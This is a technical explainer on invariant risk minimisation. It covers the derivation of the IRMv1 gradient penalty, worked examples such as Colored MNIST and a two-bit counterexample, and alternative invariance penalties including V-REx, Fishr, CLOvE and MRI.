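# Invariant risk minimisation: how the invariance penalty works, how its weight is chosen, and when it fails

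## Learning from several environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training a machine-learning model to keep working when the data change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for training data that come from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, where some patterns hold in one source but weaken or reverse in another. The method looks for a predictor that relies only on patterns common to all the sources, in the hope that these will also hold in new ones.

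The motivating example for invariant risk minimisation is a network that tells photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most people photograph cows on green pasture and camels in deserts, so the network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. The top tag for a cow in an alpine pasture was "cow", at 99% confidence, but the top five tags for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow".

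Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave at fixed spots in the wild. Their classifier, trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, misclassified 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from nine other locations in the region. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first, so the background is probably not the only thing that changes between cameras. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) similarly argues that when newer image models are less accurate on unusual backgrounds, this does not by itself prove that they relied on the background.

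Much larger training sets have not removed the problem. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from 11,225 questions about images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They traced 124 of the errors to a misleading feature, using human review and tests on synthetic images with and without the suspected feature. In one error, GPT-4o mistook a person walking with ski poles for a skier. Fifteen now-old models answered 23% to 51% of the synthetic misleading questions correctly, compared with 64% to 85% of ordinary ones. This gap is partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept only cases that at least one of three strong models got wrong. Still, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats links between objects and their usual backgrounds as a continuing cause of errors.

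### Environments and risk

An environment is one source of data with its own distribution: one hospital, one camera, one country. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its average loss there,

Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)],

where X is the input, Y the label and ℓ a measure of error such as the squared difference. A spurious feature is one whose relation to the label changes between environments, and an invariant feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. Grass predicts "cow" well in both countries, but not equally well, and that small discrepancy is the clue that IRM exploits.

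Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, pools the data from all environments and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss, ignoring which environment each example came from. Researchers often also shuffle the data before splitting it into training and test sets. For example, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, mixes the writers so that both sets contain a similar blend. Shuffling makes the training and test distributions more alike, but it also destroys the record of what was stable from writer to writer.

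Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor on unsampled environments by its worst-case risk, the maximum of Rᵉ(f) over all environments that could arise. In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) considers averaging over environments instead, but this would require a probability for each possible environment, which people can rarely write down. He also concedes that ERM is essentially the best available method if the test environments come from the same random process as the training environments, only average performance matters, and nothing else is known about the data.

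He adds that with unlimited data ERM would solve the cow problem unaided, because the shape of a cow always goes with the label "cow" and grass goes with it only 80% or 90% of the time. The network fails because its data are finite and it has more parameters than examples. A harder case for ERM is when the spurious feature is the better predictor in every training environment, however much data there is.

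### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues build such a case from a structural equation model. This is a recipe for generating data: a list of assignments, one for each variable, each of which computes that variable from its direct causes and some independent random noise. Running the list from top to bottom produces one data point. Their Example 1 has three lines:

- X₁ ← noise of variance σ²
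- Y ← X₁ + noise of variance σ²
- X₂ ← Y + noise of variance 1

So X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The second line is the causal mechanism of Y, the process by which its direct causes produce it. An intervention replaces one or more lines of the recipe, for instance by setting X₂ to a million regardless of Y, and so creates a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues count an intervention as valid if it creates no causal loops, leaves the expected value of Y given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the variance of the noise in Y within a finite range. The set of all environments contains every environment that valid interventions can produce.

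Now take training data from two environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20, and predict Y by least squares. The weights depend on which variables go into the regression:

| Regression of Y on | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 20/21 | 40/41 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 |

The weights in the last row of the table come from estimating the noise in Y and adding that estimate to X₁. Y equals X₁ plus the noise in the second line of the recipe. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals that noise plus a disturbance of variance 1, so the best estimate of the noise is σ²/(σ² + 1) times the difference.

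With X₁ alone, the mean squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other; adding X₂ reduces it to below 1 in both. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments therefore puts a weight of 15/16 on X₂. If an intervention then sets X₂ to a million, the prediction is off by more than 900,000, and the squared error approaches 10¹². Since X₂ could take any value, the only linear predictor with a finite worst-case risk is the one that predicts Y to be X₁ and gives X₂ no weight.

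Robust optimisation, which minimises the worst training risk instead of the average, still produces a predictor that relies on X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, its solution is also a solution for some weighted average of the training risks, so it interpolates between the training environments. In Example 1, minimising any such average gives X₂ a weight between 10/11 and 20/21. Domain adaptation in its common form, which looks for features with the same distribution in every environment, also fails. It rules out X₁, the right feature, because the variance of X₁ doubles from one environment to the other.

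What does single out X₁ is the first row of the table. Its weight is the same in both environments.

### Testing subsets of variables

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) had already turned this kind of stability into a statistical procedure called Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP). ICP assumes that the mechanism that generates the target variable, including its noise, is the same in every environment, which is reasonable as long as nobody intervenes on the target itself. A regression of the target on all its direct causes then leaves residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted values) with the same distribution in every environment. If the regression omits a cause or includes an effect, the distribution of the residuals will often differ between environments.

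ICP tests every subset of the input variables. In the faster of the two versions that Peters and colleagues give for linear models, the analyst fits one regression to the pooled data for each subset, and rejects the subset if a test finds that the mean or variance of the residuals differs between environments. The output is the set of variables that appear in every subset not rejected.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes with probability at least 95%. Whenever it passes, the intersection contains only true causes. ICP therefore rarely names a false cause, though it may miss some true ones. With only one environment, even the empty subset passes, so the intersection is empty and ICP correctly makes no causal claim. To recover all the causes, ICP needs sufficiently varied environments. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, a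 separate intervention on each variable other than the target is sufficient, though fewer are often enough.

ICP assumes that the noise in Y has the same distribution in every environment, and it can select the wrong variables when this is false. In Example 1, the noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the residuals from regressing Y on X₁ differ and the test rejects X₁ alone, the only correct subset. Regressing Y on both X₁ and X₂ in the pooled data leaves residual variances of about 0.92 and 0.96. It would take thousands of data points to tell these apart, so in a small sample ICP could well accept this incorrect subset.

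The difficulties are worse for images. The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, so a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, or about 10²³⁶. Peters and colleagues suggest screening the variables beforehand or limiting the size of the subsets. This helps with genes or survey answers but not with pixels, because, as Arjovsky points out, no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label. A cow, for example, can appear in different places in different photographs. Any causal structure is among the things in the picture, so a method for images has to learn features that identify those things.

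### The invariant predictor

Arjovsky and colleagues also look for stability, but in learned features rather than subsets of variables. A representation Φ turns an input into features, and a function w turns the features into a prediction. They call w a classifier even when the prediction is a number. Φ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if a single w achieves, in every environment, the lowest risk that any classifier using those features can achieve.

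For the two most common losses, squared error and cross-entropy, there is an equivalent form that is easier to picture. The best prediction from a set of features is then the expected label given those features, so one classifier can be optimal everywhere only if

E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h]

is the same in every environment, for every feature value h that the environments share. This asks less than ICP does. The expected label must match, but the spread around it may differ, and so X₁ passes in Example 1 despite the change in noise.

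A constant feature can also satisfy the invariance condition, even though it predicts nothing, so the original IRM problem asks for the lowest total training risk among all pairs of Φ and w that satisfy the condition in every training environment. In Example 1, only two linear predictors satisfy it, X₁ and the constant zero, and X₁ has half the risk. The exact problem is very hard to solve for a neural network because checking the condition means solving another optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty on a squared gradient.

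Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions exactly when it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y. The definition of invariance does not involve a causal graph, so it can be applied to pixels. In *From Causal Graphs to Causal Invariance*, Bottou quotes with approval a summary from Cloudera's Fast Forward Labs, according to which IRM makes invariance, rather than the graph, the defining feature of causality.

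### Colored MNIST

To test the idea on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset in which they controlled the spurious feature themselves. Colored MNIST has two training environments and one test environment, and each image goes through the following steps:

1. The image receives a preliminary label: 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 if it shows a digit from 5 to 9.
2. A random flip reverses this label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
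3. The image receives a colour, red for a final label of 1 and green for 0, except that the colour disagrees with the label with probability 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

This task differs from the cow example in its 25% label noise, which caps the accuracy of any predictor that uses only the digit's shape at 75%. A predictor that uses only colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Colour is therefore the better predictor in training, as X₂ is in Example 1, and it has the same role in how the data are generated: shape helps to determine the label, and the label helps to determine the colour. In the test environment, the colour rule is right only 10% of the time, and a network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained by ERM was only 17.1% accurate.

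A digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 75% in all three environments. A red image has label 1 with probability roughly 80% in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and 10% in the test environment. The difference between 80% and 90% is the only evidence in the training data that colour is an unreliable predictor.

### What the method needs

For IRM to turn a warning of that kind into a reliable predictor, six premises have to hold.

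1. The penalty detects non-invariance. A computer minimises a number, and that number has to be large whenever the best classifier differs between environments and small only when it does not.
2. A good penalty weight can be found. The coefficient λ sets how much invariance counts against training accuracy, and in real use somebody has to choose it without labelled data from the test environment.
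3. The cost in accuracy is acceptable. On Colored MNIST, giving up colour means going from 85% on average in the training environments to 75% at best.
4. The training environments suffice. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution and reveal nothing, so the environments have to differ in the right respects, and there have to be enough of them.
5. Invariant means causal. The equivalence covers the full set of valid interventions; Arjovsky notes that a smaller set can admit further invariant predictors, with the causal one only one among many.
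6. Training reaches the solution. Even for linear predictors the penalised objective is non-convex, so where the optimiser ends up depends on where it starts.

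## From the invariance constraint to a gradient penalty

The original IRM problem chooses a representation Φ and a classifier w together:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e.

Here w∘Φ is the whole predictor, Φ followed by w. The second line is the invariance condition, and the minimisation inside it makes this a two-level problem. Every step of gradient descent on Φ changes the best classifier in each environment, so each step would require retraining all of those classifiers. The constraint also either holds or fails, so it doesn't show which small change would improve a candidate that fails.

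### Building the penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that an ordinary optimiser can reduce:

Σₑ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ is the penalty weight. What remains is to find a good D.

They begin with squared error and a linear w, because the best classifier then has a formula. Writing Φ for the feature vector Φ(Xᵉ), the best classifier wₑ in environment e solves the normal equations of least squares,

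E[ΦΦᵀ] wₑ = E[ΦYᵉ].

The squared distance between w and wₑ, the obvious choice for D, fails even in Example 1, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Let the representation be (X₁, cX₂), where c scales the spurious feature, and let w be (1, 0), which uses only X₁. The invariant representation has c = 0. For any other c, the best classifier puts a weight of σ²/((σ² + 1)c) on the second feature, since a large weight can offset a small c. The squared distance is therefore (σ²/(σ² + 1))²·(1 + 1/c²), which grows without bound as c approaches zero but drops to zero at c = 0.

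The alternative that Arjovsky and colleagues adopt is the amount by which w violates the normal equations, |E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦYᵉ]|². In Example 1 this is c²σ⁴, a smooth bowl with its lowest point at c = 0. With σ² = 10, the two candidates compare as follows:

| c | Squared distance between classifiers | Squared violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
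| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

Gradient descent on the distance would push c away from zero, making the model rely more on the spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the distance approaches zero for large c. In this example it levels off at about 0.83 instead, but it still decreases as c moves away from zero.

Training could still shrink the penalty towards zero without making anything more invariant. Multiplying Φ by 0.01 and w by 100, for example, leaves the predictor unchanged but makes the squared violation 10,000 times smaller. Fixing w in advance and training only Φ prevents this. It rules out no predictors, because a flexible Φ can absorb any invertible change to w. If the fixed w is (1, 0, …, 0), only the first feature reaches the output, so Φ can produce a single number and w can be the scalar 1. Φ is then the entire predictor, and w is a dummy classifier.

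For squared error, the derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, taken at w = 1, is 2E[Φ(Φ − Yᵉ)]. That is exactly twice the violation of the normal equations. Written as a derivative, the penalty no longer depends on squared error, and this gives the practical method, IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)²] over Φ.

It works with cross-entropy or any other convex, differentiable loss. If the network has several outputs, the same scalar multiplies all of them.

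### Why a single scalar can be enough

Reducing the classifier to one number looks drastic. Theorem 4 of the original paper justifies it for linear predictors, which multiply the input by a vector of weights v. For convex, differentiable risks, the theorem states that v is equivalent to some linear representation with a single classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

vᵀ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 for every environment e.

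The gradient ∇Rᵉ(v) points in the direction in which changing the weights raises the risk fastest. The condition requires the gradient to be perpendicular to v, so slightly lengthening or shortening v leaves the risk unchanged.

For the proof, let v = Φᵀw, where Φ is now a matrix. If w is optimal on top of Φ, then Φ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0, and multiplying by wᵀ gives the condition. Conversely, if v satisfies the condition, v can serve as a representation with one output, and the scalar 1 is an optimal classifier for it in every environment.

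In Example 1, the causal predictor is v = (1, 0), and the gradient of its risk is (0, −2σ²), so more weight on X₂ would lower the risk in both environments, and ERM would add it. But the gradient has no component along v, so the predictor satisfies the invariance constraint.

For squared error, each environment's condition defines an ellipsoid in the space of weights, and an invariant predictor has to lie on all of these ellipsoids. In Example 1 they are two ellipses that meet at exactly two points, the causal predictor (1, 0) and the useless predictor (0, 0). In general, the ellipsoids intersect in several separate pieces, one of which contains zero, so the penalised problem is non-convex.

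### What the gradient measures

The penalty measures whether rescaling the predictor's outputs would lower the loss in an environment. The predictor is underconfident there if scaling the outputs up would lower the loss, and overconfident if scaling them down would.

Suppose a predictor for Colored MNIST uses only colour and assigns 85% probability to the label that the colour suggests, which is the best it can do on the pooled data. Colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so the predictor is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second. With cross-entropy loss, the derivatives for the two environments are +0.087 and −0.087. They cancel in the pooled data, so ERM corrects neither error. Squaring each derivative before adding them gives a penalty of 0.015. A predictor that uses only shape and assigns 75% probability to its answer has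 a penalty of zero, but its loss, summed over the two environments, is 0.28 higher. The penalty weight has to be large to outweigh that difference.

Training uses mini-batches, small random samples of the data, which give a noisy estimate of the derivative. On average, the square of this estimate exceeds the true squared derivative by the variance of the estimate. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by drawing two independent mini-batches from the same environment and multiplying their derivatives. The product can be negative at a given step, but its average is exactly the squared derivative. Their sample code gets the two mini-batches by splitting a shuffled batch into its odd and even positions.

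On Colored MNIST, a network trained with IRMv1 reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for one trained with ERM and 73.0% for one that saw only greyscale images. So the penalty can remove most of a network's reliance on colour, at least on this dataset, which was built to demonstrate the method.

### A non-invariant predictor with zero penalty

Theorem 4 covers only classifiers that are linear in the features, whereas the definition of invariance allows w to be any function. Arjovsky and colleagues knew of this gap. A representation that always outputs zero has zero penalty, yet it is not invariant if the average label differs from zero, because a classifier that could add a constant would do better. The risk term would normally rule out such a poor predictor. They left open whether the two terms together rule out every non-invariant predictor.

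Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that one can, using a problem with two input bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, x₁, is a copy of Y that is flipped with probability 10% in every environment. The second bit, x₂, is another copy, flipped with probability 20% in the first training environment, 25% in the second and 90% in the test environment. The problem is like Colored MNIST, with x₁ in place of shape and x₂ in place of colour, but the probabilities are different.

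With squared error, the only invariant predictors are 0.8x₁ and the constant zero. To see what else has zero penalty, consider a predictor f = p·x₁ + r·x₂. The derivative is zero when E[f²] = E[fY], which works out to

p² + r² + 1.6prm = 0.8p + rm,

where m is 1 minus twice the flip probability of x₂: 0.6 in the first training environment and 0.5 in the second. The equation has to hold for both values of m, so the terms that contain m must cancel. One way is to set r = 0, which gives the invariant predictors. The other is to set p = 0.625, and the remaining terms then give r = ±0.331. The predictor 0.625x₁ + 0.331x₂ therefore has zero penalty even though it uses the spurious bit.

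It also has a lower training risk than 0.8x₁. As the penalty weight grows, IRMv1 moves towards whichever zero-penalty predictor has the lowest training risk, and here that is the wrong one. The mean squared errors are:

| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant: 0.8x₁ | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ: 0.625x₁ + 0.331x₂ | 0.302 | 0.335 | 0.765 |
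| ERM: 0.692x₁ + 0.246x₂ | 0.300 | 0.322 | 0.607 |

IRMv1 does worse in the test environment than ERM, which it was meant to improve on. Adding more environments of the same kind would not help, because once the terms in m cancel, the penalty is zero for every flip probability of x₂.

The scalar test misses the problem because two errors offset each other. When both bits are +1, the predictor outputs 0.956, which is slightly too high because the average label is 0.946 in the first training environment and 0.929 in the second. When x₁ is +1 and x₂ is −1, it outputs 0.294, which is too low because the average labels are 0.385 and 0.5. Scaling up all the outputs would reduce the second error and worsen the first, and the effects on the loss cancel exactly in each environment. The definition of invariance is stricter, and the predictor violates it because the average label at an output of 0.956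 differs between the two environments.

Using more features under a linear classifier does not change which predictors pass the test. If a linear classifier is optimal on top of ten features, its output passes the scalar test, and any output that passes can itself serve as a single feature. The gap is therefore between linear classifiers and unrestricted ones.

With squared error, a false solution like the one in the counterexample exists only if the first bit flips less than about 14.6% of the time. Colored MNIST's 25% label noise is above this threshold, but the original experiment used cross-entropy, to which the threshold does not apply. In the two-bit problem, the false solution also affects only the size of the error. All three predictors in the table give x₁ the larger weight, so if the sign of the output decides the label, each is right 90% of the time in every environment. Still,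 the counterexample disproves the premise as stated, because zero penalty does not imply invariance even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

### Stronger penalties

The direct fix is to test the predictor with a richer classifier. Suppose the dummy classifier also adds a multiple t of the cube of the output, so that w(f) = f + t·f³. In the two-bit problem, the derivative of the risk with respect to t, at t = 0, is 0.011 in the first training environment and 0.030 in the second. Including these derivatives in the penalty would rule out the false solution, because cubing changes large outputs more than small ones and the errors no longer cancel.

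However, each added term detects only one more kind of distortion, and a network with thousands of possible output values can be wrong in as many ways. An unrestricted classifier would detect them all, but it would need a good estimate of the average label at every output value in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues ran into this problem on Colored MNIST. Their IRMv1 network was least invariant at the extreme outputs, where they suspected there were too few examples to measure the difference between environments.

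Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, keep the classifier linear and change the measure of error instead. Their starting point is the Gram matrix E[ΦΦᵀ], which records how strongly the features vary and overlap. For squared error, they show that the risk of any classifier w equals the lowest achievable risk plus

(w − wₑ)ᵀ E[ΦΦᵀ] (w − wₑ).

IRMv2 uses this excess risk as the penalty and sets w to the best classifier on the pooled data, rather than to a fixed scalar.

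Up to a constant factor, the gradient penalty equals this excess risk multiplied by a number between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. If the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, meaning that some combination of features barely varies, the gradient can be tiny while the excess risk is large. This happens in Example 1 for small c. With σ² = 10 and c = 0.01, the violation of the normal equations is 0.01, but the classifier (1, 0) has a risk 9.1 above the minimum.

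The excess risk also has a drawback here. It is 9.1 for every non-zero c, because the best classifier can undo any rescaling of a feature. Its gradient with respect to c is therefore zero at every non-zero c, so gradient descent cannot reduce it. This was the reason for moving to the normal equations.

Khezeli and colleagues designed IRMv2 with a different counterexample in mind. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) constructed a representation that hides the spurious features on nearly all training inputs and reveals them on inputs far from the training data. The representation's gradient penalty can be made arbitrarily small, yet its accuracy is worse than chance in sufficiently different environments. Khezeli and colleagues prove that the Gram matrix is badly conditioned in this case, with a smallest eigenvalue close to zero relative to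 the largest. This explains the tiny gradient, but the excess risk is also small, because a better classifier could improve only on the rare training inputs where the spurious features show. IRMv2 does not solve the two-bit problem either. When the false solution is the only feature, the scalar 1 is the best classifier in both training environments, so the excess risk is exactly zero.

Experiments comparing IRMv2 with IRMv1 gave mixed results. IRMv2 was the only method to beat guessing on the second of three synthetic problems, but IRMv1 had about half of IRMv2's error on the unscrambled version of the third. On the Colored MNIST environment with reversed colours, IRMv2 reached 20.9% accuracy and IRMv1 63.3%, even though Khezeli and colleagues chose the settings for both using labelled data from that environment.

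### Solving the two-level problem directly

Another response is to drop the penalty and return to the original constraint. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) recasts the constraint as a game with one player per environment. Each player controls its own classifier, and the prediction is the average of all the classifiers. The players take turns adjusting their classifiers, each trying to lower the risk of the averaged prediction in its own environment. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when no player can lower that risk further by changing only its own classifier.

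Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that adding two allowed classifiers, or multiplying one by a number, always gives another allowed classifier. With two players, either player can make the average equal any allowed classifier u by choosing 2u minus the other player's classifier, so a player would change the average if it were not already the best classifier for that player's environment. The theorem holds for nonlinear classifiers, so the loophole in the two-bit problem does not arise.

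Finding an equilibrium is hard because no known method guarantees it for games of this kind. Ahuja and colleagues tried two versions, F-IRM, in which the classifiers work on the raw image, and V-IRM, which also trains a shared representation. On a coloured version of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the training accuracy of F-IRM swung between about 88% and 75%. When accuracy peaked, the average of the players' classifiers relied heavily on colour. The player from the environment where colour is less reliable then adjusted its classifier to counteract this until the reliance almost vanished, and the other player restored it.

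A theorem by Ahuja and colleagues suggests why F-IRM does not converge. The best prediction from a full colour image uses the colour, and colour is more informative in one environment than in the other, so the game has no equilibrium when the classifiers are flexible enough. Ahuja and colleagues stop training at a low point of the cycle, when accuracy drops below a threshold that they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. The good results therefore depend on this stopping rule as well as on the game.

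| Test accuracy over ten runs (mean ± standard deviation) | Colored MNIST | Colored Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| F-IRM | 59.9% ± 2.7 | 69.3% ± 5.8 |
| V-IRM | 49.1% ± 3.4 | 70.2% ± 1.5 |
| IRMv1 | 62.8% ± 9.6 | 55.3% ± 12.4 |

The games' results vary less from run to run than IRMv1's, and they are much better on the clothing images. On the digits, V-IRM does no better than random guessing.

Another approximation comes from meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt well after a few further steps. The classifier can take a few gradient steps in each environment, and the solver then differentiates through those steps to update Φ. This avoids training every classifier to convergence, but memory use grows with the number of steps, and after only a few steps a classifier may still be far from optimal.

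The choice of solver matters even when the penalty stays the same. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares two ways of solving IRMv1 on one regression task and three classification tasks. With a plain penalty method, the training and test risks were 0.69 on all three classification tasks. This is the natural logarithm of 2, the cross-entropy of a predictor that always gives each class a probability of 0.5, so training had almost certainly collapsed to the constant solution. An augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight on each constraint during training, avoided the collapse on most of the tasks. On the regression task, it reached a risk of 0.23 in training and 0.62 in the test environment, while an oracle predictor had 0.46 in both. This suggests that the predictor still used the spurious feature, since its risk was far below the oracle's in training but above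 it in the test environment.

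## Other invariance penalties and what each holds constant

Most methods related to IRMv1 also minimise the sum of the training risks plus λ times a penalty. They differ in the quantity that the penalty compares between environments, such as the risk, a gradient, or the covariance between prediction and label. No single quantity suits every problem, because which quantities stay constant for the causal predictor depends on how the environments differ.

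The original IRM constraint holds the expected label at each feature value constant across environments, but IRMv1 is a weaker constraint. With squared error, it requires only that E[fY] = E[f²] in each environment, and both sides can change from one environment to the next. For the false solution of the two-bit problem, both sides equal 0.698 in the first training environment and 0.665 in the second. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya regard this as the basic design flaw of IRM. The method checks each environment against the predictor's own output and never compares two environments directly.

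### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities are correct on average, so that 90% of the patients to whom it gives a 90% chance of illness are in fact ill. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, ask for this in every training environment at once:

E[Yᵉ | f(Xᵉ) = α] = α for every environment e and every output α.

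If 85% of patients given the same score are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on something that differs between the hospitals. A classifier that is calibrated in every environment satisfies the original IRM condition. Conversely, Wald and colleagues prove that any invariant classifier can be calibrated in every training environment by relabelling its outputs, without raising its squared error.

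Their penalty, CLOvE, adds up the following term over the environments:

(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) k(rᵢ, rⱼ).

Here n is the number of examples, rᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives its chosen class on example i, and cᵢ is 1 if that choice is right and 0 otherwise. The function k is large when two confidence levels are close, so overconfidence at one level cannot cancel underconfidence at a distant level. Such cancellation lets the false solution in the two-bit problem pass the IRMv1 test. In that problem, Wald and colleagues find that CLOvE is zero only for the correct invariant classifier and a constant classifier, and the risk term rules out the constant one.

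The formula does leave a smaller gap, because it groups examples by confidence and so puts predictions of 20% and 80% in the same group. If the true rates are 25% and 85%, and the two predictions are equally common, the classifier is right 75% of the time when it predicts 20% and 85% of the time when it predicts 80%. The average is 80%, which matches the stated confidence, so the penalty is zero even though both predictions are too low. A difference in how common the illness is could cause such errors.

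### Equal risks

V-REx drops the classifier altogether and compares the risks. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, define it as

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + λ·Var(R¹(f), …, Rᵐ(f)),

where m is the number of training environments.

The idea comes from robust optimisation, which protects against mixtures of the training environments. A mixture gives each environment a weight between 0 and 1, but Krueger and colleagues also allow negative weights, as long as the weights sum to 1. Colored MNIST needs negative weights to match its test environment, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, compared with 80% and 90% in the two training environments. The weights are 8 and −7, since 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. Nothing else differs between the environments, so any predictor's test risk is exactly 8 times its risk in the 80% environment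 minus 7 times its risk in the 90% environment. A predictor with the same risk in both training environments therefore has that risk in the test environment too.

V-REx also solves the two-bit problem. For the predictor p·x₁ + r·x₂, the two training risks are equal only if r = 0 or p = 1.25. Setting p = 1.25 gives a mean squared error of at least 0.5625, compared with 0.36 for the invariant predictor 0.8x₁, so a large penalty weight leads to the invariant predictor.

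V-REx also has an advantage under covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation of the label to the full input does not. The best predictor from the full input then already satisfies the IRM constraint, so IRM gives a flexible network no improvement over ERM, but V-REx still has an effect. Suppose that 10% of the inputs are of a rare kind in one environment and 50% in another. If the average loss is c on common inputs and r on rare ones, the two risks are 0.9c + 0.1r and 0.5c + 0.5r, which are equal only when c = r. V-REx therefore puts more emphasis on reducing the loss on the rare inputs.

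Krueger and colleagues tested this on three variants of Colored MNIST that combine the usual colour problem with an imbalance in the classes, the digits or the shades of colour. V-REx was more accurate than IRM on all three. To check whether poor hyperparameters explained the difference, they tried 340 random combinations at each level of imbalance. At some of the stronger levels, IRM never beat guessing, while V-REx did so in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials for the three variants.

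The same pressure to equalise risks does harm when the rare inputs have higher loss only because they are noisier. The model cannot lower that loss, so it can equalise the risks only by predicting the common inputs worse. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and found that V-REx did poorly on regression tasks where label noise differs between environments.

### Equal gradients

Other methods compare the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights. IGA, a 2020 method by Koyama and Yamaguchi, compares the mean gradient gᵉ, which shows how training on environment e alone would change the weights. For two environments, its penalty is

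‖g¹ − g²‖².

Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, object that averaging discards the disagreement between examples within an environment. Their method compares variances instead. For each weight, it computes the variance of the gradient over the individual examples of environment e and collects these numbers in a vector vᵉ. The penalty is

(1/m) Σₑ ‖vᵉ − v̄‖²,

where v̄ is the average of the vectors. To save memory, the implementation usually covers only the final layer.

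Fishr is closely related to V-REx. In a binary classifier, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the final bias is the error p − y, the predicted probability minus the label. If the average error is zero, the variance of this derivative is the mean squared error, so for the bias Fishr equalises a kind of risk across environments. For each of the other weights, it equalises the variance of the error multiplied by that weight's feature.

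Ramé and colleagues also argue that Fishr matches the curvature of the loss across environments, because the gradient variance approximates the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss is flat in some direction in one environment and steep in another, a small step in that direction barely changes the loss in the first but can raise it a lot in the second. But their analysis assumes that the weights are at a local minimum in every environment, and the causal predictor often is not. In Example 1, putting some weight on the spurious X₂ would lower the risk in both environments.

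### Equal covariance with the label

Huh and Baidya propose to reverse the IRM condition. IRM holds the expected label constant given the prediction; their method, MRI, holds the expected prediction constant given the label:

E[f(Xᵉ) | Yᵉ = y] is the same in every environment, for every y.

The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that E[f(Xᵉ)Yᵉ] be the same in every environment. For a linear predictor this is a linear condition on the weights, so with squared error the constrained problem is convex and every local minimum is a global one. In the two-bit problem this expectation is 0.8p + 0.6r in one training environment and 0.8p + 0.5r in the other, which are equal only if r = 0. On the regression task where IRMv1 had a test risk of 0.62 with an augmented Lagrangian solver, MRI-v1 had a test risk of 0.46, the same as the oracle.

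Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, arrived at almost the same quantity from a different problem: noise in the inputs, such as snow that covers part of a dog. Their method, ICorr, penalises the variance across environments of

E[(f(Xᵉ) − E[f(Xᵉ)]) Yᵉ].

Despite the method's name, this quantity is a covariance rather than a correlation, because it is not divided by the standard deviations. It equals the MRI-v1 quantity when the average label is zero.

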